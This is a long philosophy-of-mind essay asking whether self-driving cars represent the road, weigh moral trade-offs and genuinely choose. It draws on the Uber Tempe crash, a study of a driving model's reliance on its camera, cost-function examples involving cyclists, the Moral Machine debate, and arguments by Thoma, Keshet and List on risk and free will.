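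The main objection to these accounts, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*, is that they cannot settle exactly what a mechanism's function is. Training could produce the same track whether its function was to indicate cyclists or narrow moving objects that the car must not hit. Godfrey-Smith's *Indication and adaptation* (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

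Teleosemantic theories hold that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts, a feature that *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (Godfrey-Smith, 1998) describes as controversial. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce the weights of Waymo's network. The copy would drive just as well, but because it was never trained, its states would apparently be about nothing. Anyone who finds this absurd will look to what the car can do now to explain what its states are about. Godfrey-Smith nevertheless credits teleosemantic theories with explaining error better than their naturalistic rivals do.

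### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo SUV driving itself with a human operator at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded about her:

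| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
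| 1.5 | other | stationary; partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane; fully in its path |

Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and started again from a typical goal for the new class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably continue along the lane, but it gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the planner received a series of apparently new objects that were either standing still or heading up the next lane.

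The software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross between crosswalks, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it discarded her history as its designers had programmed it to do. But the planner relied on the system's predictions, and the SUV continued at about 44 mph, which was safe only if nothing was about to cross its lane. Judged by that use, the predictions were false. On Millikan's approach, this looks like misrepresentation rather than malfunction.

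Changing a spreadsheet's heading can turn a bad steering prediction into a correct house price, but no change of labels would have made Uber's prediction harmless, because the planner would have used it in the same way and driven into Herzberg. This is a reason to reject the sceptical view that "stationary" and "bicycle" were only words for Uber's engineers, just as "house price" is only a heading.

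This distinguishes the car from the spreadsheet on the engineer's desk, but the standard is easy to meet, and the wired spreadsheet would meet it too. If it misclassified a line of tar in its camera image as the edge of the lane, it would turn the wheel the wrong way, whatever the column was called. Uber's engineers had also written the classes and the goals, so the functions that made the predictions false came from people, as the doorbell's function did. The crash therefore supports the claim that a car's states can be false about the road, but it doesn't show that their intentionality is intrinsic.

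Misperception also explains only part of the crash. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had correctly placed Herzberg in the SUV's path, but it still did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause whenever avoiding a collision would take more than a set amount of braking, because it worried about violent braking at false alarms. During the pause, the system was to check the hazard while the operator took over, but nothing alerted her that the pause had begun. If the permitted braking could not prevent the crash after the pause, the software only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not allowed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

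The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving, might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. The revised software kept an object's history when its classification changed.

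The operator simply wasn't looking. She looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing and weak state oversight as contributing factors. The agency does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

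Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Driving without the camera

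Uber's software made too little use of Herzberg's past motion, but a newer kind of driving system, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, may rely too much on the past motion of the car it drives. A VLA model is a neural network that takes camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (May 2026), He, Lu and colleagues tested how much one such model depends on its images.

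The researchers used the 3-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA, a driving model that anyone can download. At each step, the model receives one image from a front camera and a text prompt with the car's current state and its motion over the previous three seconds. They degraded or removed the image without retraining the model, then tested it on recorded drives, where its output cannot affect what happens next, and in a closed-loop simulator that stages dangerous situations.

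On the recorded drives, the model's planned positions over the next three seconds were on average 31.1 centimetres from where the human driver went. When He and colleagues replaced the image with random noise, the error rose to 32.3 centimetres. With no image, it was 33.3 centimetres, only 7.1% higher than with the original image.

A driving model can score well on recorded drives while hardly using its camera, because a car that has been moving straight at a steady speed will usually do the same for the next three seconds. The road engineer could predict much of the car's path by extending a line in her spreadsheet.

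The images mattered more in the simulator. Removing them lowered the model's safety score by 14.6%, from 1.555 to 1.328. In one scenario with a stationary vehicle ahead, the model slowed down with the image but kept driving towards the vehicle without it. So the model responds, at least sometimes, to what is in front of the camera.

But the model drove poorly even with clear images. It collided in 76.6% of scenarios with them and 79.3% without, so there was little room for losing the images to make its driving worse. Some other results are puzzling. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% lowered the safety score by 31.5%, about twice as much as removing the image. Shuffling blocks of the encoded image raised the score by 8%. He and colleagues suggest that the scrambled scene may have made the model more cautious, but this result is also a reason not to draw strong conclusions from differences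 of a few per cent. They tested only one model and say that others may behave differently.

The experiment matters for Dretske's account, which requires a state not only to correlate with the road but also to have come to control the car's movements because of what it indicates. If a network can reduce its training error by continuing the car's recent motion, training is less likely to give its visual states that role. Researchers might find activity inside the network that reliably marks a cyclist, but if that activity doesn't affect the steering or the brakes, the car isn't responding to seeing the cyclist.

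If Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash is right, however, the car's braking must have depended on its sensors, because its previous few seconds of motion carried no information about the girl. That is good evidence that the car responded to something in the road, although a rolling bin of the same size might have made it brake just as hard.

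## Weighing: how cars and people trade one consideration against another

A car that has detected a cyclist ahead still has to weigh his safety against other things, such as its passenger's time and the rule against crossing the centre line. Many driving systems do this with a cost function, a weighted sum of each path's drawbacks. The road engineer could write a simple one:

cost = w₁ × risk + w₂ × delay + w₃ × line-crossing

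The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each drawback counts. They differ from the weights inside a neural network, which seldom stand for anything an engineer could name.

### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose the car can stay behind the cyclist, squeeze past him inside its own lane, or pull out over the centre line and give him plenty of room. These invented figures already include the weights:

| Path | Risk | Delay | Line-crossing | Total |
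|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 1 | 20 | 0 | 21 |
| Pass close | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Pass wide | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

Passing wide has the lowest total, so the car pulls out. If the engineer raises the penalty for crossing the line from 5 to 20, the total for passing wide rises to 27 and the car squeezes past the cyclist instead, even though the road and the cyclist haven't changed. The switch happens when the penalty passes 13.

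She could do all of this in her spreadsheet, with one row for each path and a formula that finds the smallest total. So the arithmetic of weighing doesn't separate the car from the spreadsheet.

The moral content of the weights is easier to see when they have units. Suppose each second of delay adds one penalty point, and so does each 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting someone. Hitting someone then adds 100,000 points, the same as 100,000 seconds of delay, or about 28 hours. Few engineers would defend that trade-off if they saw it written down. If an engineer makes risk count ten times as much and leaves the line-crossing penalty at 5, the totals are 30 for following, 57 for passing wide and 200 for passing close, so the car waits.

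The formula also adds the risk and the delay as if they fell on one person, although the cyclist bears most of the risk and the passenger bears the delay. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a related worry about expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If one of two people must suffer a harm and both outcomes are equally bad, the theory seems to provide no reason to prefer a fair coin toss to simply picking the victim.

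A real car also makes many choices in a row without knowing everything that matters. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) models driving as a partially observed Markov decision process. The system never sees the full state of the world, so it holds a belief, a set of probabilities over possible states, and picks actions based on their expected total reward over time.

Suppose the cyclist is near the top of a hill, and there is a 1-in-10 chance that an oncoming car is hidden behind it. If pulling out in front of that car carries a risk penalty of 200, passing wide now has an expected risk penalty of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 24.5, for a total of 31.5. Passing close has a lower total, 20. The car could also follow for three seconds until it can see over the hill, then pass wide at once if the road is clear, or five seconds later if it isn't. Ignoring the slight risk of following, that plan has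 the lowest total, 3 + 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 17 = 15.5. A careful driver who hangs back to look makes the same trade, usually without numbers.

### Where the weights come from

Engineers can choose the weights themselves, run the car in simulation and adjust the weights until it drives acceptably. Thoma describes the standard approach as listing goals, such as arriving quickly, saving fuel and avoiding accidents, and specifying trade-offs that reflect their relative importance. The method is open to inspection, but designers must already know how much each goal matters relative to the others.

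They can also use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the weights from human driving. Suppose a skilled driver minimises the cost function above. If she passes the cyclist wide, 7 plus her line-crossing cost must be less than 20, so that cost is below 13. If she stays in her lane on a broader road, where passing close would cost only 12, her line-crossing cost must be above 5. More recordings narrow the range.

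Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that the recordings alone can never determine the weights, because if every weight is zero, all paths score the same and any behaviour is optimal. The method also assumes that people make trade-offs consistently, and Roff cites the Allais paradox as evidence that they don't. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million, and no single set of utilities produces both preferences. Even a consistent driver may have bad priorities, and a car that learns from people who pass cyclists too closely will learn to do the same.

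In a network trained by imitation, nobody writes down a weight for crossing the line, and there may be no single number inside that corresponds to one. Engineers can still measure the trade-off from outside by showing the network the same cyclist on progressively narrower roads and noting where it stops passing and starts to follow. Economists estimate what people will pay for safety in much the same way. If the engineers dislike the result, they can't edit a cell as they could in a spreadsheet, so they must add examples or penalties and retrain the network.

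### How people weigh

Psychologists often describe quick human choices as the accumulation of evidence up to a threshold. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a driver who is judging whether the oncoming lane is clear has a running total of evidence, x, that changes from moment to moment:

dx = v dt + σ dW

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence comes in, and a better view raises it. The term σ dW is random noise. The driver judges the lane clear when x reaches +a and blocked when it reaches −a. If x starts at zero, her chance of error is 1/(1 + e^(2va/σ²)) and her average decision time is (a/v) tanh(va/σ²).

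With v, a and σ all set to 1, and time in seconds, the driver is wrong about 12% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average to decide. Doubling the threshold a cuts the errors to about 2% but raises the average decision time to 1.93 seconds. Setting the threshold therefore trades delay against risk, and a driver in a hurry may lower hers without noticing.

Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen review the evidence from brain studies in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making* (2007). In the best-known experiments, monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots, some of which drift together, and report the direction with an eye movement. Certain neurons in the parietal cortex fire faster and faster as a monkey watches, and their firing rate climbs more steeply when more of the dots move together. Just before the eyes move, the rate reaches about the same level regardless of how strong the motion was. This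 looks very much like x approaching a threshold. But Leor Katz and colleagues reported in 2016 that temporarily silencing that area barely affected monkeys' choices, so the neurons may reflect a decision that other parts of the brain produce.

The dots also test only a judgement of fact. Judging whether the lane is clear is similar, but deciding how much the cyclist's safety matters is a different kind of question. Researchers have fitted related models to choices between snacks. In these models, the running total tracks how much more a person wants one snack than the other, which is closer to weighing, though the models take the person's wants as given. A spreadsheet can do all this too, with a column of noisy numbers, a running total and a cell that changes colour at the threshold.

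In an emergency, a driver has little time to weigh one consideration against another. Marc Green reviewed studies of braking in *"How Long Does It Take to Stop?"* (2000) and estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to move their foot to the brake when they expect the signal, about 1.25 seconds when the signal is ordinary but unexpected, such as brake lights ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters their path. At 30 mph, a car travels about 20 metres in 1.5 seconds. A driver who brakes for a child that quickly has not compared the child's interests with anyone else's.

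Most driving involves no emergency and hardly any thought. The philosopher David Armstrong described a long-distance lorry driver who "comes to" and realises he has been driving for miles without being aware of it. He must have kept to his lane and slowed for bends. If he passed a cyclist, he probably left his usual gap. His habit serves as a cost function, and he may be unable to state its weights, just as NVIDIA's engineers could not read them off their network.

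People can also question the weights themselves. Suppose a driver squeezes past a cyclist on her way to work and sees in the mirror that he has nearly fallen. That evening she asks herself why saving twenty seconds had seemed worth the risk, and whether her lateness should count at all against a stranger's safety. She decides it shouldn't. The next morning she hangs back behind another cyclist, and after a month she does so without thinking.

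### Which of these is deliberation?

It would be better to keep the word "deliberation" for what the lorry driver did that evening, when she treated her own priorities as something she might have got wrong. If the word covered any process that combines considerations and ends in a movement, then the driver would be deliberating at every bend, and so would the wired spreadsheet if someone gave it a running total. The word would then be useless for telling the three cases apart.

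Aristotle's view of deliberation is a problem for this proposal. He held that we deliberate about means, not ends, so a doctor considers how to heal a patient, not whether to. In his sense, a system that compares several ways past a cyclist is at least doing the kind of thing that deliberation involves, and Waymo's name "Think Slow" for its vision-language model is easier to justify. But the driver's evening thoughts fit his description better than they first seem to. She took it for granted that she valued both safety and punctuality, and asked how someone who cares about both should drive. In answering, she changed how much each counted.

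The car does not reconsider its priorities afterward, as a driver can. Its cost function or training objective defines what counts as better, and nothing in the published descriptions of Waymo's system suggests that the car can reject that standard as mistaken. When engineers decide that their cars pass cyclists too closely, they reconsider the priorities and change the car. So the car does the quick weighing and the company does the reflecting, while a human driver does both.

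Someone could build a car that revised its own cost function, perhaps by raising the weight on risk whenever cyclists complained, but it would be following a rule its designers had fixed in advance. People are partly bound in this way too. The driver judged her impatience by a concern for others that she probably learned as a child and never chose. The difference may be only in how much each can question. She could also question that concern, or ask whether complaints are a fair guide, without anyone having planned for her to do so.

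### The Moral Machine and the trolley debate

If people must supply the weights, one proposal is to ask the public. From 2016 to 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a website called the Moral Machine. Each visitor saw 13 scenes in which a self-driving car was about to kill someone, and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve and kill someone else. The researchers varied nine factors, including how many people would die, their ages, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from about 40 million decisions collected in 233 countries and territories.

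Visitors' clearest preferences were to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries, and the preference for saving women was stronger in a group of mostly Latin American countries. Visitors from poorer countries were more lenient towards jaywalkers. The sample was huge but not representative, since visitors had chosen to come to the site and many were young men.

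The results show what these visitors preferred, which may not be what a car ought to do. Roff draws this distinction between modelling moral dilemmas and solving them. In 2017, a German government ethics commission had already ruled out choosing between victims by age or sex in unavoidable accidents, so a majority for saving the young would not have settled the question in Germany.

Others object that such dilemmas are a poor model of driving. An article in The Conversation argues that a driver has no time for a moral judgement just before a crash, so it is unrealistic to expect one from a car. That is true of the driver in Green's 1.5 seconds, but it matters less for the car, because its designers can spend months on the case beforehand. Thoma makes the better objection that the website's scenes contain no uncertainty, whereas a self-driving car has only probabilities for where the people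 around it will move.

Johannes Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, adds that the scenes require an odd combination of circumstances. The car must have too little control to avoid killing someone, but enough to choose the victim. He thinks ethicists should study mundane situations instead, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. Julian De Freitas and colleagues similarly argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that true dilemmas are very rare, that a car could hardly detect when it was in one, and that it would do better to pursue the simple goal of avoiding harm.

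Training also poses a practical problem. Roff notes that a learning system would have to go through trolley-like cases hundreds or thousands of times, and that its designers would have to specify in advance which outcome was right. Philosophers have not agreed on the right outcome, and optimisation cannot settle the question.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Geoff Keeling argues that the dilemmas are useful even if cars rarely face them, because they isolate one moral consideration from the others. Physicists use a frictionless slope to study gravity in much the same way. For example, a case in which nothing else differs can help us decide whether a passenger's life should count for more than a cyclist's. The answer matters in ordinary driving, where the car shifts small amounts of risk between the two many times a day.

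This is a good reply to the charge that dilemmas are unrealistic, but it gives the engineer little help in setting weights. She may learn from a dilemma that the cyclist and the passenger count equally, and still not know whether the penalty for crossing the line should be 5 or 20. De Freitas and colleagues' goal of avoiding harm doesn't settle the number either, since the car would avoid the most harm to cyclists by never passing them.

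### One driver's risk and a fleet's

Applying conclusions about dilemmas with certain deaths to roads with small risks also requires a separate argument. According to Thoma, moral philosophers, including Keeling, often assume they can leave questions of risk to decision theorists. She thinks this is a mistake, because the right attitude to risk may depend on whose choice it is.

In one of her cases, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill him. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car coming up behind will crash into it, killing the two people in that other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the car stays in its lane and 0.002 if it changes lanes. A risk-neutral car, which decides only by expected deaths, changes lanes.

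Thoma thinks many human drivers would stay in lane, even with time to reflect, to rule out killing two people. They would be risk averse, accepting a worse average outcome to avoid the worst possible one. She finds this neither irrational nor immoral. We normally allow people some leeway about risk, as when someone takes a guaranteed £100 over a 50% chance of £300.

Now suppose that a designer must choose one policy for 100,000 such cases. Always staying in lane would kill about 300 people. Always changing lanes would kill about 200, with only about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths. The designer can therefore be almost sure that always changing lanes will save lives, even though changing lanes seems reckless to a single driver. Thoma concludes that the designer would be unreasonable to refuse that policy.

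Thoma does not think this shows that cars should be risk-neutral. She thinks the right attitude to risk depends on whether a car acts as a proxy for its user or for the designers and regulators who control many cars at once. If it acts for the user, it should sometimes be risk-averse, and perhaps let the user choose a setting, but the fleet will then almost certainly kill more people. If it acts for the designers and regulators, it will sometimes do things on the user's behalf that the user would reject after careful thought. Thoma sees a real drawback either way and offers no general solution.

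Her calculation assumes that the cases are independent and the probabilities correct. A fleet makes the second assumption risky, because every car runs the same software. If the true chance of a crash from behind were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, changing lanes would kill about 400 people, and the error would affect all 100,000 cases. Human drivers misjudge such chances too, but not all in the same direction. The designer therefore has reason to be cautious about her estimates even if she is neutral about risk.

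The argument gives a reason why copying a good driver's choices may be the wrong aim for a fleet, but it does not show that the car is more of an agent. If a thousand hospitals set doses with the same spreadsheet, its author would also be making one large choice in place of many small ones by individual doctors.

### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

So far the weighing has depended on someone putting the considerations into a formula. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral judgement will never fit into one. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) reconstructs the argument, a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could codify it as an exhaustive list of principles, and since nobody can do that, no machine can exercise moral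 judgement.

Their main support for the claim that nobody can codify moral judgement comes from moral philosophy. John McDowell, following Aristotle, wrote in 1979 that the best generalisations about conduct "hold only for the most part". He argued that however subtle the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further, denying that moral judgement rests on general principles at all.

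The cost function in the cyclist example illustrates McDowell's point. If a small girl is cycling behind her father, with a gap between them just long enough for a car, the formula may favour passing her and pulling into the gap, because the risk of touching either of them is low. Most drivers would see at once that they shouldn't cut a child off from her father in traffic. The engineer can add a fourth term for families, but it won't cover a teacher leading a line of nervous pupils, or a rider who waves the car past because he wants to stop.

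The argument is weakest in claiming that a machine needs such a list. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser overlook machine learning, in which programmers tell a system how to generalise from examples without stating the moral principles. NVIDIA's network learned from steering angles alone to find the edge of a road, and a network could perhaps learn to leave families together from recordings of people who do so.

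Purves and his co-authors could reply that a trained network is itself a code, since it consists of a finite set of numbers and exact instructions for using them. A computer would then need a code by definition. But McDowell was talking about rules that a person could draw up and apply, and his examples give no reason to think that a formula with billions of terms must fail in the same way. The argument works only if "codify" means one thing for machines and another for morality.

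Delphi was an early attempt to teach a machine moral judgment from people's verdicts on short descriptions of situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) defends learning from examples partly by arguing that society has reached no consensus on general moral principles. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that when a system extracts general principles from people's verdicts and judges new cases by them, it goes beyond describing what people think and takes a position on what is right, whatever its makers intended.

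Such systems can also get the verdict right for superficial reasons. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) note in *Discerning What Matters* that other researchers had flipped language models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally relevant. Kilov's team therefore tested something closer to weighing. They asked six language models to identify the morally relevant features of 12 published cases, say how much each one mattered and why, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would need to know. Then 590 people compared the answers in pairs, some from models and some from ordinary people.

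Four of the six models did significantly better than the people at picking out the relevant features, and three did better at weighting them. No model did significantly worse on any measure, even though the researchers compared the models with only the best human answer to each case. But those cases came already edited down to what mattered, and the models might have seen them in training. When Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them.

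A follow-up with newer models, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable. It gave eight models 1,000 moral cases, then repeated them with irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories added. The models often listed a different number of features, but what they listed stayed much the same in meaning. This shows stability more than accuracy, because a model that overlooked the same feature both times would also count as stable. The researchers' claim that models do well on the plain cases relies on earlier comparisons with people.

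Even a correct and stable answer might be an imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses this as the "facsimile problem", in which a model may reproduce the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. These experiments also gave the language models written descriptions of who was involved and what was happening to them. A car would have to work out from camera images that the girl is following her father.

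These results count against the claim that a system needs an explicit list of principles before it can track what matters morally. They don't yet show that a driving system can track it. A car that stayed behind the girl might only be copying drivers in its recordings who did the same. The evidence would be stronger if the car also held back behind the teacher and her pupils when its training data contained no similar group and it had no rule that mentioned them.

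## Selecting: whether settling on one path is a choice

After a car scores the ways past a cyclist, it must take one of them. In the earlier example, the car passed wide because that option had the lowest total. Most people would say that it chose to do so. Whether they are right depends partly on how the machine gets from several possibilities to one, and machines do this in quite different ways.

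### Four ways to arrive at one answer

The engineer's regression has no possibilities to narrow down. It converts an offset of 2 decimetres into a correction of 3.33 degrees without comparing that value with 3.32 or 3.34. Least squares did select one line over all others, but that happened before she typed in the offset.

Spreadsheets can also search for a best value. In Microsoft Excel, an add-in called Solver does this. The user names a cell to make as small or as large as possible, the cells that Solver may change, and any limits on them. Suppose the engineer wants to know how much room, d metres, a car should leave a cyclist. She assumes that the risk falls as the gap widens, while the drawbacks of moving further out into the road grow:

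cost = 8/d + 2d

At a gap of 1 metre the cost is 10. Solver computes the cost at a slightly wider gap. The cost is lower, so Solver keeps widening the gap until a small change either way would raise the cost. It stops at 2 metres, where the cost is 8. At 3 metres the cost would be 8.67.

Solver's search seems to be just another way of calculating a minimum. It compares alternatives and returns the best one, which is much of what people mean by choosing, but the engineer could instead use calculus to get the formula √(8/2), which gives the same 2 metres without comparing any alternatives.

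How a system reaches its answer can matter, but comparing alternatives is not enough for choice. Solver's numbers get their meaning from their headings, as the numbers did in the steering sheet that became a table of house prices. Under other headings, the same search gives the number of crates of oranges, in hundreds, that a shopkeeper should order at a time, and Solver can neither leave the gap nor order the oranges.

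A planner that uses a cost function does much the same with trajectories. It returns

τ* = argmin C(τ)

where C(τ) is the total cost of a trajectory τ, and "argmin" means the trajectory for which that cost is lowest. ("Argmax" is the equivalent for the highest score.) Ties aside, the same candidates and costs always produce the same result.

A generative model may instead assign a probability to each option and draw one at random. Suppose a network gives passing wide a score of 2, following a score of 1 and squeezing past a score of 0. A formula called the softmax turns each score z into a probability:

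pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T sets how strongly sampling favors the highest score. At T = 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the car would squeeze past in roughly one in 11 such encounters. At T = 0.5, the probability of squeezing past drops below 2%. As T approaches zero, the car almost always passes wide, and sampling becomes argmax, which engineers who work on language models call greedy decoding.

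### Determinism, and why randomness doesn't help

A familiar objection is that none of these machines chooses, because its program and inputs determine the outcome. Given its sensor readings and weights, the planner could only have passed wide, whereas a person who chooses could have done something else.

But the human driver may be in the same position. According to determinism, earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including what goes on in her brain as she approaches the cyclist. If determinism rules out choice, the objection excludes her as well as the car, unless human choices escape determinism. Libertarians about free will (the name is unrelated to politics) believe that they do. As *Against Coercion* (2026) summarises their view, free agency requires a genuinely indeterministic world and a source of indeterminism within the agent.

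Most software calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, so rerunning the program with the same value and inputs produces the same path. But an engineer could install a cheap circuit that derives random numbers from electronic noise, and the car could use those numbers to sample its paths. It would be strange if changing the source of the numbers turned a calculation into a choice.

Suppose the car draws the 9% option, squeezes past and clips the cyclist's elbow. It could have done otherwise, since slightly different noise would have sent it wide, but its information about the cyclist and its scores for the three paths would have been the same. Drawing at random gives those scores less control over what happens. If a random event in a driver's brain made her jerk the wheel, we would call it a spasm and blame her less.

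Many libertarians accept this and ask for more than randomness. Robert Kane, one of the best known, places the indeterminism in moments when a person is torn between two courses of action and has reasons for each. She acts for her own reasons whichever one she takes. Critics doubt that this is more than luck. But even if Kane is right, his account applies to the car only if the car has reasons of its own, and a noise circuit cannot provide them.

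Compatibilists think that free choice and responsibility are possible even if determinism is true. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60% of philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. On their view, freedom and responsibility depend on whether an act results from the person's own judgement or from something like a compulsion. If they are right, a planner may make choices even if it is deterministic.

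### Keshet's argument

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, accepts that free will does not depend on indeterminism, and still denies that language models have it. Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concerns transformer-based models, the kind of network behind most chatbots, including versions that also process images. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

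1. Only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based models lack both intrinsic intentionality and that ability.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

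Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deception expresses a commitment, so only the deceiver can be blamed. The second premise relies on what keeping a promise requires. The promiser must understand what she promised and be able to recognise later whether she did it. Her intention must therefore mean something to her, however an observer interprets it. The third premise treats free will as acting for reasons and regarding the act as one's own, without requiring any further power.

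Most of the paper defends the fourth premise. Keshet thinks that a language model, because it learns to predict the next token in human text, learns regularities in language without grasping what the words refer to. Keshet draws on Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary to support this. Keshet also thinks the model has no unified point of view from which it could endorse or disown an output. Sampling doesn't change this, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Nor does having a model write out several solutions and keep the most frequent or consistent one, since in Keshet's view the model never treats the solutions as competing reasons.

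Keshet is right about sampling, but the argument depends mainly on intrinsic intentionality and on owning one's actions. If engineers set the temperature to zero, the model no longer samples, and the fourth premise is as strong as before.

In an appendix, Keshet answers several objections. One appeals to the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Keshet replies that the strategy's success shows how we model a system, not that the system's beliefs mean anything to it. Functionalists object that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or a computer. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs would not prove that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a good answer to someone who cares only about behaviour, but functionalists usually also care about the causal organisation inside the system.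 Against them, Keshet mostly restates the second premise.

Keshet replies to compatibilists that they too require an agent to respond to reasons, while these models follow statistical correlations. In Keshet's example, a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. But many people also contradict themselves in this way. Researchers could test whether a model can reconcile the two statements when someone points out the conflict, and the fact that it is built on statistics does not settle the result in advance.

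### Whether the argument reaches cars, and people

Keshet's first three premises do not mention language models, so if they are true, they apply equally to cars and people. Applying the fourth to a car requires new evidence. Keshet's point about models that learn only from text clearly does not apply to a driving system, which learns from sensor readings and whose outputs move a vehicle.

Keshet extends the point to models that take in images, which often make too little use of the images and rely mainly on text. The driving model that hardly needed its camera on recorded drives had a similar fault. But a car that brakes for a child who has just run into the road isn't merely continuing a familiar pattern of words or motion.

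Keshet also writes that models do not sample during training and learn without "iterative self-correction". That is true of the first stage of training a language model and of plain imitation learning for a car, but not of reinforcement learning, which many recent language models also go through.

The claim about owning one's actions applies to cars more easily. A driving system keeps track of which vehicle it controls, which engineers call the "ego vehicle". Its planner can predict what will happen if its own car, rather than the van in front, pulls out. But this is much less than regarding a close pass as something it did and perhaps shouldn't have done. When a car passes a cyclist too closely, the engineers who review the log are the ones who regret it.

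The argument may also apply to people. Keshet says that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise how a language model operates. But this comes close to the Redescription Fallacy, since a driver's brain can also be described in low-level terms. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so Keshet needs to explain what brains have that networks lack, but does so no more precisely than Searle did.

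Keshet also begins by defining free will as the capacity to determine one's actions in a way "not reducible to external causation alone". If determinism is true, a strict reading of this definition may leave nobody with free will, since everything a driver does has causes from before her birth. The milder wording of the third premise works better, because an ordinary adult passes while a toddler or a sleepwalker fails. A lorry driver who "comes to" after miles of inattentive driving also passes, since he can recognise the driving as his even if he wasn't thinking about it at the time.

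### List's three conditions

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, sets an easier standard. He holds that anything has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different things it could do. And it must have causal control, meaning its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Someone who commits a premeditated crime normally meets all three, but someone who causes harm while sleepwalking doesn't.

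Under List's two-part test for causal control, a state makes the difference to an act if the act would not have happened without it and would happen again with it in similar circumstances. Engineers could run this test on a car in simulation. They could delete the cyclist from the car's list of objects and see whether it still pulls out, then restore him on a slightly different road and see whether it pulls out again. The wired spreadsheet would pass a similar test on its offset cell, so a fairly simple system can technically meet this condition.

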